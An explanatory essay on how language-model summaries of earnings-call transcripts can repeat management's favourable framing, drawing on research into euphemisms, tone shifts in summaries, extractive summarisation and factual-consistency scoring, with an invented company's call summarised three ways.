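# Why language models repeat management's framing when they summarise earnings calls

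## Earnings calls and the difference between repeating and analysing

An earnings call is a conference call in which a listed company's executives present its latest results to investors and answer questions. Most listed companies hold one every quarter. The chief executive (CEO) and chief financial officer (CFO) usually speak first, giving scripted statements called prepared remarks. A question-and-answer session (Q&A) follows. Most of the questions come from sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and publish earnings forecasts for the companies they cover. Data vendors sell verbatim transcripts of the full call.

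Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reduce the transcript of an earnings call to a paragraph in seconds. That paragraph may get every figure right and still present the quarter as the executives would wish, as though an independent reader had examined the results and reached the same view. This can happen because much of the transcript is advocacy.

Earnings calls are voluntary. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, proposed letting companies file financial reports twice a year instead of four times. Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026) explains that each company would still decide how often to hold calls. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* reports that an SEC official gave the same assurance about both calls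 and guidance, which is management's published forecast of the company's results. A company that chose semiannual reporting could therefore hold a call about a quarter for which it files no report, leaving less information to check the executives' account against.

The prepared remarks are long enough to leave room for persuasion. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, collected 35,203 transcripts of calls on annual results from 5,370 US companies and found that management's remarks averaged about 3,000 words. Analysts issue many forecasts straight after the calls, so they hear these remarks while they are forming their opinions.

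Executives have reasons to care what those opinions are. Suslava (2021), in *Stiff Business Headwinds and Uncharted Economic Waters*, reviews research that links how results are delivered to managers' pay and reputation. For example, a more positive tone in earnings announcements is associated with share sales by the CEO, and companies adjust the tone of their press releases before share issues and mergers. Delaying bad news can also help executives, because later good news may offset it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*, 75% of executives' sentences about productivity on calls from 2000 to 2025 described an increase, as did 95% of those that linked productivity to AI. Productivity usually does rise, so the 75% is not in itself a sign of distortion.

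Framing is the choice of emphasis, comparison, order and wording that influences how people understand the same facts. Nobody can present results without framing them, since something has to come first. Spin is framing that makes results look better than the reported figures support.

### Common framing devices

Readers judge a quarter's profit by comparing it with another figure, and management chooses that figure. Suppose last year's quarter included a one-off gain from the sale of a factory. If management mentions the gain, readers subtract it from last year's profit, and this year looks better by comparison. If last year's quarter had included a one-off loss instead, the company would look better if management didn't mention it, because the loss keeps last year's profit low. Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found this pattern in quarterly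 announcements. Managers were more likely to single out a past gain on the sale of property than a past loss, and more likely to do so when it helped them avoid a negative earnings surprise.

Adjusting profit changes the figure for the current period. Companies report official results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and many add a measure of their own that leaves out costs they regard as unusual, such as the charges for closing sites and laying off staff. Free Writings' *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2025) traces two decades of SEC concern that such measures can distort performance and mislead investors. An SEC rule requires companies to give the matching official figure equal or greater prominence in filings and earnings releases; Deloitte's *3.3 Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence* reproduces the staff guidance. JD Supra's *Navigating the Maze* notes that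 this requirement does not apply to the earnings call. An executive may talk at length about the adjusted margin and mention the official one only briefly, so a model given only the transcript gets the less regulated version of the results.

When results are poor, executives often blame causes outside the company. Suslava cites Zhou (2014), who found that managers on calls attributed weak performance to the weather and the economy. "Headwinds" is a euphemism that also places the cause outside the company. Other euphemisms in Suslava's collection include "speed bumps" for missed targets and "rightsizing" for layoffs. In November 2018, General Motors announced that it would "unallocate" several car plants, meaning that it would close them. Suslava searched more than 78,000 call transcripts from 2002 to 2016 using a dictionary of such terms and found that about 70% of companies used at least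 one. Companies used them more often after falling earnings and disappointing share returns. When management cuts guidance, it may similarly say that it is "updating" or "refining" the forecast.

The order of information also matters. Press releases often put positive information first instead of spreading it through the text, according to research summarised in JD Supra's *Food for Thought Part 10*. Executives can similarly choose the order of their prepared remarks, which come before the Q&A.

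Management has the least control over the Q&A, though it can decline to answer. Zakolyukina, Gow and Larcker (2019), in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, used linguistic patterns to identify explicit refusals, such as "we do not disclose those numbers", and found them in response to about 11% of questions. The published version, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), adds that questions with a negative tone, or that ask for more detail, are more likely to be refused. Some refusals have legitimate reasons. Companies answer fewer questions about their products where competition is stronger, and fewer about future performance shortly before they raise capital, when a careless forecast could bring a lawsuit. The 11% also excludes replies in which an executive talks fluently about something else. Suslava cites a related tactic from Lee (2016), who found that managers covered up underperformance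 by answering analysts with passages from their own script.

### One invented call, summarised three ways

In this invented example, a company reported quarterly revenue of $520m, up 4% from $500m a year earlier. A recent acquisition contributed $30m, and revenue from the rest of the business fell 2% to $490m. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes $31.2m of restructuring charges, was $78m, or 15% of revenue. After those charges, operating profit was $46.8m, or 9% of revenue, down from $60m, or 12%, a year earlier. Management lowered its full-year revenue guidance from $2.15bn to $2.10bn.

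On the call, the CEO opens with the 4% growth and a "strong" adjusted margin, and later speaks of "refining" the guidance. An analyst asks whether volumes (the number of units sold) have fallen. The CFO replies that customer engagement is a priority. All the dollar amounts above are in the transcript, though a few are mentioned in passing.

A summary that echoes the call might read:

> Revenue grew 4% to $520m, and the company delivered a strong adjusted operating margin of 15%. It refined its full-year revenue guidance to $2.10bn. Customer engagement remains a priority.

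With attribution, the same content becomes:

> The CEO highlighted revenue growth of 4%, to $520m, and described the adjusted operating margin of 15% as strong. The CEO also said the company was "refining" its full-year revenue guidance to $2.10bn. The CFO called customer engagement a priority.

A critical summary would be different in substance:

> Revenue rose 4% to $520m only because of an acquisition; without it, revenue fell 2%. Operating profit dropped from $60m to $46.8m, and the margin from 12% to 9%, after restructuring charges, which management excludes from its 15% figure. Management cut full-year revenue guidance by $50m. The CFO did not answer when asked whether volumes had fallen.

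A fact-checker with the transcript would find no error in any of them. "Strong" is an opinion, and "refined" is an odd word for a $50m reduction, but the new guidance is $2.10bn. Nobody on the call states the 2% fall, but it can be calculated from three figures that are stated.

Echoing is restating a source's framing in the model's own voice, without attributing or testing it. An echoing summary misleads because the reader takes "strong" to be the model's judgement when it is management's. Echoing differs from sycophancy, a model's excessive accommodation of its user, because the person who asks for the summary may have no stake in the company and no opinion of its quarter.

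Attribution means reporting a claim as the speaker's instead of as fact. It is easy, since it requires no arithmetic, and it lets readers know that the claim comes from an interested party. But they still don't learn what that party left out. Someone who read only the attributed summary would know that the CEO liked the margin, but not that operating profit had fallen by more than a fifth.

A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source supports. All three summaries are faithful, so a test of faithfulness alone cannot tell them apart. Checking a summary for errors will not catch echoing, because the echoing summary stays closest of the three to the executives' words.

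Critical analysis means testing a speaker's claims against the figures, earlier statements and what the speaker left unsaid. In the example, the transcript alone is enough for this. Other cases may require last quarter's call or the filed accounts, and a strict test of faithfulness would penalise a summary for using material outside its source. The critical summary would have overreached if it had said that volumes fell, because lower prices may have caused the drop in revenue outside the acquisition, and the CFO confirmed nothing by changing the subject. Testing a claim can also favour the company. If the restructuring is a one-time cost, the 15% margin may be the better guide to next year, and a good critic would mention it.

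### What framing does to human readers

Human readers of financial disclosures do not reliably see through framing either. Suslava compared the wording of earnings calls with share prices and found that companies whose managers used more euphemisms saw their shares fall on the day of the call, so investors did take the words as bad news. The shares then kept underperforming for three months, which suggests that investors had underreacted. Suslava said of euphemisms, "They work," in an interview for the Los Angeles Times article *Why economic headwinds are suddenly to blame for everything* (2024).

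Companies that use euphemisms are often in trouble, which could depress their shares whatever the wording. Two findings make that explanation less convincing. Euphemisms in analysts' questions about the same companies had no such association with later returns. The delayed fall also disappeared on days when few other companies reported and grew on days when many did, as one would expect if investors must pay attention to decode a mild phrase and are too busy to do so on those days.

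Other work finds that readers respond to presentation without being misled by it. Cheng, Roulstone and van Buskirk, in *Are investors influenced by the order of information in earnings press releases?*, found that the market responded more strongly to information that came earlier in a release, after controlling for its language. In a 2017 post on the same research, Cheng and colleagues judged the response appropriate, given how managers in their sample chose what to emphasise; if anything, investors reacted too little. Headlines may have a different effect. A study by Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh, publicised by the American Accounting Association, found that investors over-reacted to figures in the headline of a release, because managers tended to put temporary good performance there. Both results concern press releases, and they need not conflict, since putting a number in a headline is a much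 less subtle way to emphasise it than changing the order of paragraphs.

Archival studies like these cannot control which companies make which disclosures. *Investors' evaluations of strategic prior-period benchmark disclosures in earnings announcements* (Krische, 2005) varied the disclosure in a controlled experiment and found that a clear description of a one-off gain or loss in the earlier period changed how investors used that period's earnings to judge the current ones. The flattering comparison therefore affects readers regardless of which companies use it.

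Matera tried to compare versions of the same earnings call with the same numbers but different wording, which no one can arrange with working analysts.

1. Matera turned the prepared remarks of each call into numerical vectors with FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, after masking every figure and date so that only the wording could matter.
2. Matera combined the vectors with accounting and market data and trained prediction models on them. One predicted how far analysts' forecasts would depart from the latest earnings, another how far earnings themselves would change.
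3. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrote the remarks to strengthen one trait at a time, such as optimism or talk of risk, under instructions to keep the figures as they were. A second copy of Llama 3 checked the rewrites, and Matera discarded those that failed.

The predicted effect of a trait is then a simple difference:

PTE = F(S, rewritten remarks) − F(S, original remarks)

Here F is a trained prediction model and S is the company's accounting and market data, which stay the same in both terms. Matera calculated the difference separately for analysts' forecasts and realised earnings. If the rewriting moves the forecasts more than it moves the earnings, analysts are over-reacting to the trait.

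Analysts over-reacted to optimism and under-reacted to discussion of risk and uncertainty. On these estimates, an analyst would forecast better by giving optimistic passages less weight and cautious ones more. What executives say is still informative, since adding the text to the financial data reduced the models' prediction errors by roughly 7 to 13%, for realised earnings as well as for forecasts.

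The estimates are a model's predictions about analysts, and no analyst was observed reading a rewritten call. The rewriting can also change the content of a call. In one of Matera's sample pairs, a quarter "in line with our expectations" becomes "excellent, surpassing expectations". The figures are the same, but an executive who said the second version would be making a different factual claim. The sample for risk adds raw material inflation and weak European demand, which the original did not mention. Some of the effect that Matera credits to narrative may therefore come from new content. The direction of the result fits Suslava's finding about softened bad news, which came from a quite different method. That agreement is a better reason to believe the result than the precise size of any estimate.

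The tone of a company's earnings press release can also differ from that of the accompanying call. *Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compared the two and found that when they diverged, the share price drifted down afterwards and took about two months to reflect the news. Profitability and revenue growth later weakened. Company insiders sold more shares in the week after an inconsistent announcement, and the inconsistency was more common at firms that had performed badly. Trading volume also fell and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which Tabatabaei interprets as investors holding back because they could not tell what the message was.

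Tabatabaei argues that the inconsistency in tone between companies' press releases and their earnings calls is deliberate, and offers a placebo test. A language model wrote a press release from each call transcript, and its releases matched the tone of the calls far more closely than the companies' own did. The change of format alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but it may still arise because different people draft the release and the script. The share sales are suggestive, but top executives made theirs under trading plans arranged in advance, which may reflect premeditation or an ordinary schedule. The test also matters for summaries, because the model, working from the transcript alone, largely kept its tone, and a reader of the model's release would have missed the discrepancy that was the warning sign.

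Transcripts leave out some of what influences listeners, such as how clearly executives speak. Chicago Booth's *On Earnings Calls, Do Executives Mumble on Purpose?* describes a study of nearly 29,000 calls in which unclear speech was associated with bad news and subdued trading. A model that works from text processes the words without the delivery, so mumbling does not weaken the effect of management's wording.

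A summary contains only some of what management chose to disclose. In the field experiment *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025), researchers gave investors an AI-generated summary of a company's annual report during virtual conference calls. These investors asked 46% more questions than investors at companies without a summary, and their questions stayed closer to the summary's topics. More of the questions came from less experienced investors, who are perhaps the least likely to notice what a summary omits.

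### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies know that software reads what they publish. Automated downloads of US annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested whether companies changed the wording of those reports in response. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and trading software adopted it. Companies that expected many machine downloads then cut back on the listed words, compared with companies that expected few. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, and there was no such change for words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary counts as negative. On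 earnings calls, managers of companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited to voice-analysis software.

The filings in that study end in 2016, and the software of the time mostly counted words. The later version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), adds a second test around BERT, a language model released in 2018. Avoiding blacklisted words is unlikely to have much effect on a current model, which responds to whole passages, so a company that wanted to influence one would presumably adjust its framing instead.

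A randomised trial in China suggests the opposite. *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* (Lin, 2025) registered the design, which covers 2,734 online earnings conferences held between April and June 2025, where investors type questions and managers reply in writing. The researchers put the same four questions to every company, and a computerised coin toss decided whether they came in human phrasing or in a robotic style with an inquiry number attached. Ni (2025), in *Talk to AI-Equipped Investors*, reports that managers were 13% less likely to respond to the AI-styled questions, and that their tone was less positive when they did. Ni attributes part of the drop in responses to managers behaving less strategically. The trial gives clearer evidence of the change in behaviour than of its cause. Managers may see little point in charming a bot, or may fear that a bot will check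 what they write.

Executives have begun to use language models too. *More Than Human* examines earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and finds that AI-generated language has become increasingly common in them. This language is more positive than the rest, but the study finds no sign that it helps managers mislead investors. Managers with the strongest incentives to distort relied on it less.

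## Whether summaries keep, strengthen or weaken the tone of their source

In Tabatabaei's placebo test, the press releases that a model wrote from earnings calls largely kept the calls' tone. Other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in summaries by comparing the tone scores of sources and their summaries. They have mostly used news, product reviews and company filings, and their findings depend partly on how they score tone.

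### Counting changes of sentiment

The simplest score has three values. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each source text as positive, negative or neutral, and then to label its summary in the same way. Their measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

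φ = (1/n) × Σ 1[label of source i ≠ label of summary i]

Here n is the number of texts, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a model summarises ten positive reviews, and eight of the summaries are positive, one is neutral and one is negative. Then φ is 2/10, or 20%, with the neutral and negative summaries counting equally.

The researchers applied the measure to 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Four models summarised them: GPT-3.5, two small versions of Llama 3, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. On average, 21.86% of summaries had a different label from their source. Phi-3-mini raised that average by changing the sentiment of 34.5% of the reviews, while the other three each changed about 15%. Each of the four changed the sentiment of 22% to 26% of the interviews.

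Alessa and colleagues list each kind of change separately. The table adds them up, so "more positive" covers every change from negative to neutral, neutral to positive, or negative to positive.

| Model | Interviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
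| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Summaries of interviews were more positive than their source somewhat more often than they were more negative, mainly because models summarised negative interviews as neutral. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that models tend to play down praise. But for three of the four models, shifts towards a more positive tone roughly offset these changes, and only Phi-3-mini made reviews more negative clearly more often than more positive. For every model and both kinds of text, more than half of the changes in tone were to neutral, so these models weakened the tone of a source more often than they gave it a new one.

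Some of the changes may not be distortions, because GPT-4o-mini labels both texts and a mistake on either one can produce an apparent change. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complains about the storage, battery and connection, and finally returns it. GPT-3.5's summary covers all of this. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Because the reviewer returned the tablet, GPT-4o-mini arguably should have labelled the review negative too.

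This measure has a more basic problem with earnings calls, because a model that reproduced management's tone on every call would score 0%, the best possible result. The transcript of the invented call and the echoing summary would probably both be labelled positive, so they would match. The critical summary would probably be labelled negative and count as an error. Because there are only three labels, a summary could also make a cautiously positive call sound glowing without affecting the score.

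Some methods for stopping summaries from changing a text's sentiment could make echoing worse on earnings calls. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, including a prompt that tells the model to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment of the text. With the larger Llama model, the prompt reduced how often summaries changed the sentiment of interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%, but increased it for reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%. Making negative words less likely during generation worked best on reviews, lowering the rate to 13.6%. Neither improvement was large. On an earnings call, the prompt would tell the model to keep management's tone, and the other method would suppress negative words that a critical summary needs.

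### Over-weighting the opening

Executives choose what to put first. A model that leaned on the start of a transcript would therefore pick up their emphasis even if it added no slant of its own. To measure this tendency, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts and calculated how closely the summary resembled each part. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and approaches 1 when their content is alike. The primacy score is the share of summaries that are closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than 0.05:

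ψ = (1/n) × Σ 1[similarity to first third > similarity to middle third + 0.05]

The average was 5.94% and varied little between models. The typical gap was also small, with average similarity ranging from 0.828 to 0.860 for the first third and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. Even this difference isn't necessarily a fault, because an opening often previews what follows, so a good summary will resemble the opening.

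Thirds also don't match the structure of an earnings call. Prepared remarks averaged about 3,000 words in Matera's sample, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) puts management's answers in the Q&A at about 3,900 words per call for large US companies in 2024. On those averages, the first third of a transcript would be all script, the middle third a mixture of script and Q&A, and the last third all Q&A. Comparing the script directly with the Q&A would better test whether a summary favours the material that management controls most.

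Making a model cover the whole text did not reduce its tendency to favour the opening. When the researchers had the larger Llama model summarise each third of a review separately and joined the parts, average similarity to the source rose from 0.843 to 0.910, but the primacy score more than doubled, from 7.0% to 15.1%.

### Framing in news summaries

A summary's wording can influence readers without changing its sentiment label. A British news summary reported a study's finding that South African shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described a country "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries are negative, but calling the events a growing scandal adds an interpretation.

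The example comes from *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), a benchmark of 15,499 summaries of single BBC News articles, written by 27 systems. It defines framing more narrowly than the definition used for earnings calls above. A summary is "framed" if it presents the event through an identifiable lens, for example through evaluative wording, blame or selective emphasis, and "not framed" if it conveys the core event without one.

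Three OpenAI models voted on each summary. An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 of the summaries by hand, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases. Agreement between the vote and the expert labels was substantial but far from complete (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.62). Of the summaries that the models called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%. Of those that the models called not framed, the experts considered 16.3% framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi use these two proportions to correct the rates:

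framing rate = 0.778 × (share voted framed) + 0.163 × (share voted not framed)

If the voting models label 40 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 0.778 × 0.40 + 0.163 × 0.60, or about 41%. The correction assumes that the voting models make the same errors on every system's summaries. It also keeps every corrected rate between 16.3% and 77.8%, which narrows the differences between systems.

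Summaries by many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, contained framing more often than the human-written reference summaries. The human rate was 31% for health and science and about 53% for political news, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded it on politics. Older and smaller models were often below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Size does not seem to be the main cause, since the larger versions within a model family framed slightly less. Models trained further on these BBC summaries framed less than those that were not, by between 8 and 19 percentage points, which suggests that a model can learn a plainer style from such examples.

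The benchmark is limited as evidence of echoing because it records whether a summary has a frame, but not whether the article had the same one. A word like "scandal" could have come from the model or the reporter. A second limit is that length plays some part. Texts with framing averaged 147 words, against 83 for the rest, and a model that writes more than the one-sentence human reference has more room to interpret. But Pastorino and Moosavi found only a weak correlation between length and framing.

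### Tone in summaries of earnings calls

The largest comparison that used earnings calls themselves is from Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 8,537 call transcripts from 2009 to 2020, and 1,790 examples of management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the section of a US annual report in which management explains the results. The prompt asked for a summary that used only the text supplied, and set no limit on length. To score tone, the researchers counted words on the Loughran and McDonald lists, the same lists that companies with many machine readers had learned to avoid:

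sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

Kim and colleagues report that summaries amplify the tone of their source, making positive documents more positive and negative ones more negative. On their measure of tone, a text with 70 positive and 30 negative words scores 0.4. They split the calls at the median score. In the more positive half, the average rose from 0.398 for the calls to 0.424 for their summaries, while in the less positive half it fell from 0.092 to 0.082. MD&A sections showed the same pattern, although their average tone was negative.

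For earnings calls the effect is small. In the more positive half of the calls, the positive share of the counted words rose from about 69.9% in the source to 71.2% in the summary. In the less positive half, it fell from about 54.6% to 54.1%. A typical summary therefore kept management's tone and pushed it slightly further in the direction it already had. Some random variation is expected because a shorter text contains fewer of the listed words, but chance alone would not push the averages of the two halves apart.

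Kim and colleagues suggest that the model strips out hedges and boilerplate, leaving the real message clearer. Their evidence is that the tone of the summaries explains share price movements around the disclosure better than the tone of the originals does, with a greater improvement for MD&A sections than for calls. This is a fair argument that the summaries are informative, but it doesn't settle whether they are free of spin. Suslava found that prices adjust slowly to euphemisms, and Matera found that analysts overreact to optimism. If management's framing influences the market's first reaction, a summary that closely tracks that reaction may contain the same framing.

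Disney reported poor results in November 2022, and its shares fell by about 10%. On the earnings call, Bob Chapek, then CEO, gave a cheerful presentation that included a family visit to Disneyland and the success of a Halloween event called the Oogie Boogie Bash. GPT-3.5 cut nearly two paragraphs of this to one short sentence and kept the operating losses, but by the researchers' account it also kept the upbeat tone. Commentators described the call as "delusional" and "bizarre", and Disney dismissed Chapek less than two weeks later. A reader of the summary would not have learned that the CEO's mood was out of keeping with the results.

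Several features of the study limit how far it applies today. GPT-3.5 could process only a few pages at a time, so the researchers split each transcript into pieces, summarised each piece and joined the results. The prepared remarks therefore could not crowd out the Q&A, as they might when a model condenses a whole call at once. The summaries also averaged more than 2,000 words, and a model has to leave out much more when an investor wants a single paragraph. The January 2024 draft carries a notice that the researchers are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions.

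*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar rise in both kinds of emotional language when models revised people's argumentative essays. The revisions contained 37 to 54% more positive language and 24 to 38% more negative language. The paper still describes the overall pattern as a shift towards optimism, even where the human writer had been critical. Editing an essay gives a model more freedom than summarising a transcript, so these percentages are not estimates for earnings calls.

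A summary can change the tone of its source by leaving something out or by adding something. *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal, 2026) treats these as separate errors, omission and injection. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, the study used four models to summarise the risk disclosures and earnings calls of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 2005 to 2024. The echoing summary of the invented call adds nothing, but it makes the quarter sound better than it was because it leaves out the acquisition, last year's profit and the unanswered question. Counting the summary's cheerful words would not detect these omissions.

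Different methods of scoring tone also disagree. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models, each from a different company, score management's answers in 1,946 calls from 2024. The models ranked the calls by sentiment similarly, with an average correlation of 0.85, but their combined score had a correlation of only about 0.3 with sentiment from word lists. The slight amplification that Kim and colleagues found with word counts might therefore be different if a model judged the tone, and the change rates from GPT-4o-mini might be different under a word list. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are accurate, because models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes.

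All the change rates above come from superseded models. Alessa and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Phi-3, Kim and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and the news benchmark includes systems as old as GPT-2. The rates show that summaries can keep or shift the tone of a source, but they are poor estimates of how often a model released in 2026 does so. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated part of their work with newer frontier models and found that the models still disagreed, though less than before. However, those models scored transcripts rather than summarising them. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied condensed filings and calls, and found that fluent, plausible versions could still change the investment decision that followed.

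### Copying sentences instead of writing them

Older software summarised documents without writing anything. Cardinaels, Hollander and White (2017), in *Automatic Summarization of Corporate Disclosures*, compared several such programs with the summaries that companies put at the top of their own earnings releases. The program that did best, LexRank, works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into sentences and treats each one as a set of words, ignoring grammar and word order.
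2. It measures how similar each pair of sentences is, by the words they share.
3. It gives each sentence a score for centrality. A sentence scores highly if it resembles other sentences that score highly.
4. It copies out the top-scoring sentences, up to a set number, and avoids those that repeat one it has already chosen.

LexRank is an extractive method, so it can only choose which sentences to copy and cannot make them more flattering. A generative model such as GPT-3.5 writes new sentences word by word, and can merge, reorder and rephrase its source.

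Cardinaels and colleagues examined the releases of 96 large US companies for the last quarter of 2015, and found that 78 included a summary by management. These summaries had a higher share of positive words and a lower share of negative words than the releases themselves. People with investing experience then compared summaries of two real releases with the full text. They judged summaries extracted by algorithms to be less biased in the company's favour than management's. For Target, a US retailer, 35% of readers noted that management's summary lacked important information about a theft of credit-card data or the struggling Canadian business, compared with 19% for the summary extracted by the LexRank algorithm. The published version of the study, *Automatic summarization of earnings releases* (2019), uses "bias" to mean only that an account is more or less positive, and does not claim that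 the neutral account is always the best one.

A later Target release shows how extraction can bring out bad news. Management's summary left out a 5.4% fall in sales in the first quarter of 2016, and 9% of its words were positive, compared with 2% in the body of the release. LexRank's extractive summary included the fall and had much the same tone as the release.

LexRank selected the sentence because it mentioned sales and the sale of Target's pharmacy business, which both came up often in the rest of the text, not because it was bad news. When the researchers deleted either half of the sentence, or removed words such as "pharmacy" from elsewhere in the release, LexRank no longer selected it. The program does not consider whether news is good or bad, which protects against management's selection but is not critical analysis. It also does not protect against repetition. If an executive calls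 the quarter "strong" in a dozen similar sentences, those sentences become more central, and LexRank is more likely to copy one.

One advantage of extraction is that a copied sentence is recognisably the company's own, particularly if it says "we". A generative model may put the same claim in the third person, which removes that sign. But copied sentences do not form a connected account, and LexRank could not have combined three figures to show that the invented company's revenue fell 2%. Extraction also did worse on MD&A sections, where readers preferred management's summaries. The researchers suggest that repeated boilerplate there misled the algorithms.

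Kim and colleagues describe LexRank's summaries as more neutral than the original documents. For the 2016 Target release, at least, the tone of LexRank's summary was close to the original's, while management's summary departed from it. Neither team ran LexRank and GPT-3.5 on the same documents, so the difference between extraction and generation is inferred more from how the methods work than from a direct test.

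### What slanted text does to investors

Cardinaels and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects how investors value a company. They disguised the 2016 Target release as one from an invented retailer and recruited 90 people online who had investing experience. Each participant valued the shares on a scale from 0 to 100, read the release, and valued them again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the release with management's summary, LexRank's summary or no summary, and didn't tell them who or what had written the summary.

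Management's summary raised the average valuation by 7.70 points. The valuation rose by 0.41 with LexRank's summary and fell by 0.14 with no summary, a difference too small to matter. Everyone could open the full release, and the groups spent similar amounts of time on it and were about equally likely to name sales as a factor in their decision. The summary seems to have changed how participants interpreted the information more than whether they found it. White, one of the researchers, said in Texas McCombs' *To Remove Corporate Bias, Let Algorithms Summarize Earnings*, "Investors seem to buy into management's positive spin". The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had about 30 people, but the design separates the effect of the summary from the effect of the results it describes.

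A language model's summary that echoes management's framing would presumably have a similar effect, though participants in that experiment never saw one. Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Beyond Turing Test*. They asked eight finance students and five professionals with more than five years' experience to predict whether a company's shares would rise or fall in the three days after an earnings call. Participants first read a neutral summary of the call, written by a journalist or by GPT-4. They then read either a real analyst's report that argued for one side or a text that GPT-4 had written from the transcript after being told which side to take. Afterwards, they could change their predictions.

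GPT-4's texts changed 31.3% of the students' decisions and 24.7% of the professionals'. Analysts' reports changed 25.0% of the students' decisions and 28.3% of the professionals'. Three professionals with more than ten years' experience changed their decisions least often, in 15.6% of cases after reading GPT-4's texts.

Of the students' changes of mind, 76% were towards expecting a fall. Half of the students changed their minds after a negative analysis by GPT-4, but only 12% did after a positive one. Pessimism may be more persuasive, which would make repeating management's optimism less dangerous than it seems. The gap may also exist because students who already expected a rise could not be moved upwards. Among professionals, positive texts changed minds 13.6% of the time when GPT-4 wrote as an analyst and 31.8% when it wrote as a promoter of the shares. Those percentages would fit three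 and seven decisions out of 22, so a few different answers could have removed the difference.

Accuracy also fell. Both students and professionals were right about 61% of the time after reading the neutral summaries, but about 45% of the time after reading the one-sided documents, which included the analysts' reports. The 75 pairs of documents were not typical, because Takayanagi and colleagues had saved money by keeping only those in which the second document changed a forecasting model's prediction. Both the persuasion and the loss of accuracy may therefore be greater than in ordinary reading. GPT-4 was also told to take a side, whereas models that repeat management's framing do so without being told to.

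Students seem more likely than professionals to be swayed by GPT-4's analyses. On a scale of 1 to 5, students rated those analyses more convincing than the analysts' reports (4.13 versus 3.22), while professionals rated them less convincing (2.80 versus 3.48).

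## What a request to summarise asks for

Unlike the prompts in that experiment, a request to summarise an earnings call doesn't name a side, but much of the transcript already favours management's. A faithful summary of a one-sided text is also one-sided, so even a model with no weaknesses would repeat some of management's framing just by doing what was asked.

Researchers are right to insist on faithfulness, because models sometimes make things up. Sinha, Palacharla and Jagadeeshan, in *Agentic LLMs for Analyst-Style Financial Insights*, used Llama 3 to turn call transcripts into investment reports and found that it occasionally fabricated figures. They told the model to use only the data provided, and added a check that flags any number missing from the list of facts extracted from the transcript. Such a check would probably flag the most important number in the critical summary of the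 invented call, the 2% fall in revenue, because nobody on the call states it.

### How factual-consistency scoring works

Researchers who score faithfulness usually call it factual consistency. A common procedure has three steps:

1. Split the summary into short claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Look in the source for a passage that supports each claim. A person can do this, or a second language model.
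3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

consistency = supported claims / all claims in the summary

Developers can use the result to compare models, or as a reward during training. The echoing summary of the invented call contains about five claims:

| Claim in the summary | Support in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Revenue grew 4% to $520m | The CEO gives the figure |
| The adjusted operating margin was 15% | The CEO gives the figure |
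| That margin was strong | The CEO calls it strong |
| The company refined its revenue guidance to $2.10bn | The CEO speaks of "refining" it |
| Customer engagement remains a priority | The CFO says so when asked about volumes |

The score is 5/5, or 100%. Even the CFO's evasion counts as support, since the CFO did say that customer engagement was a priority.

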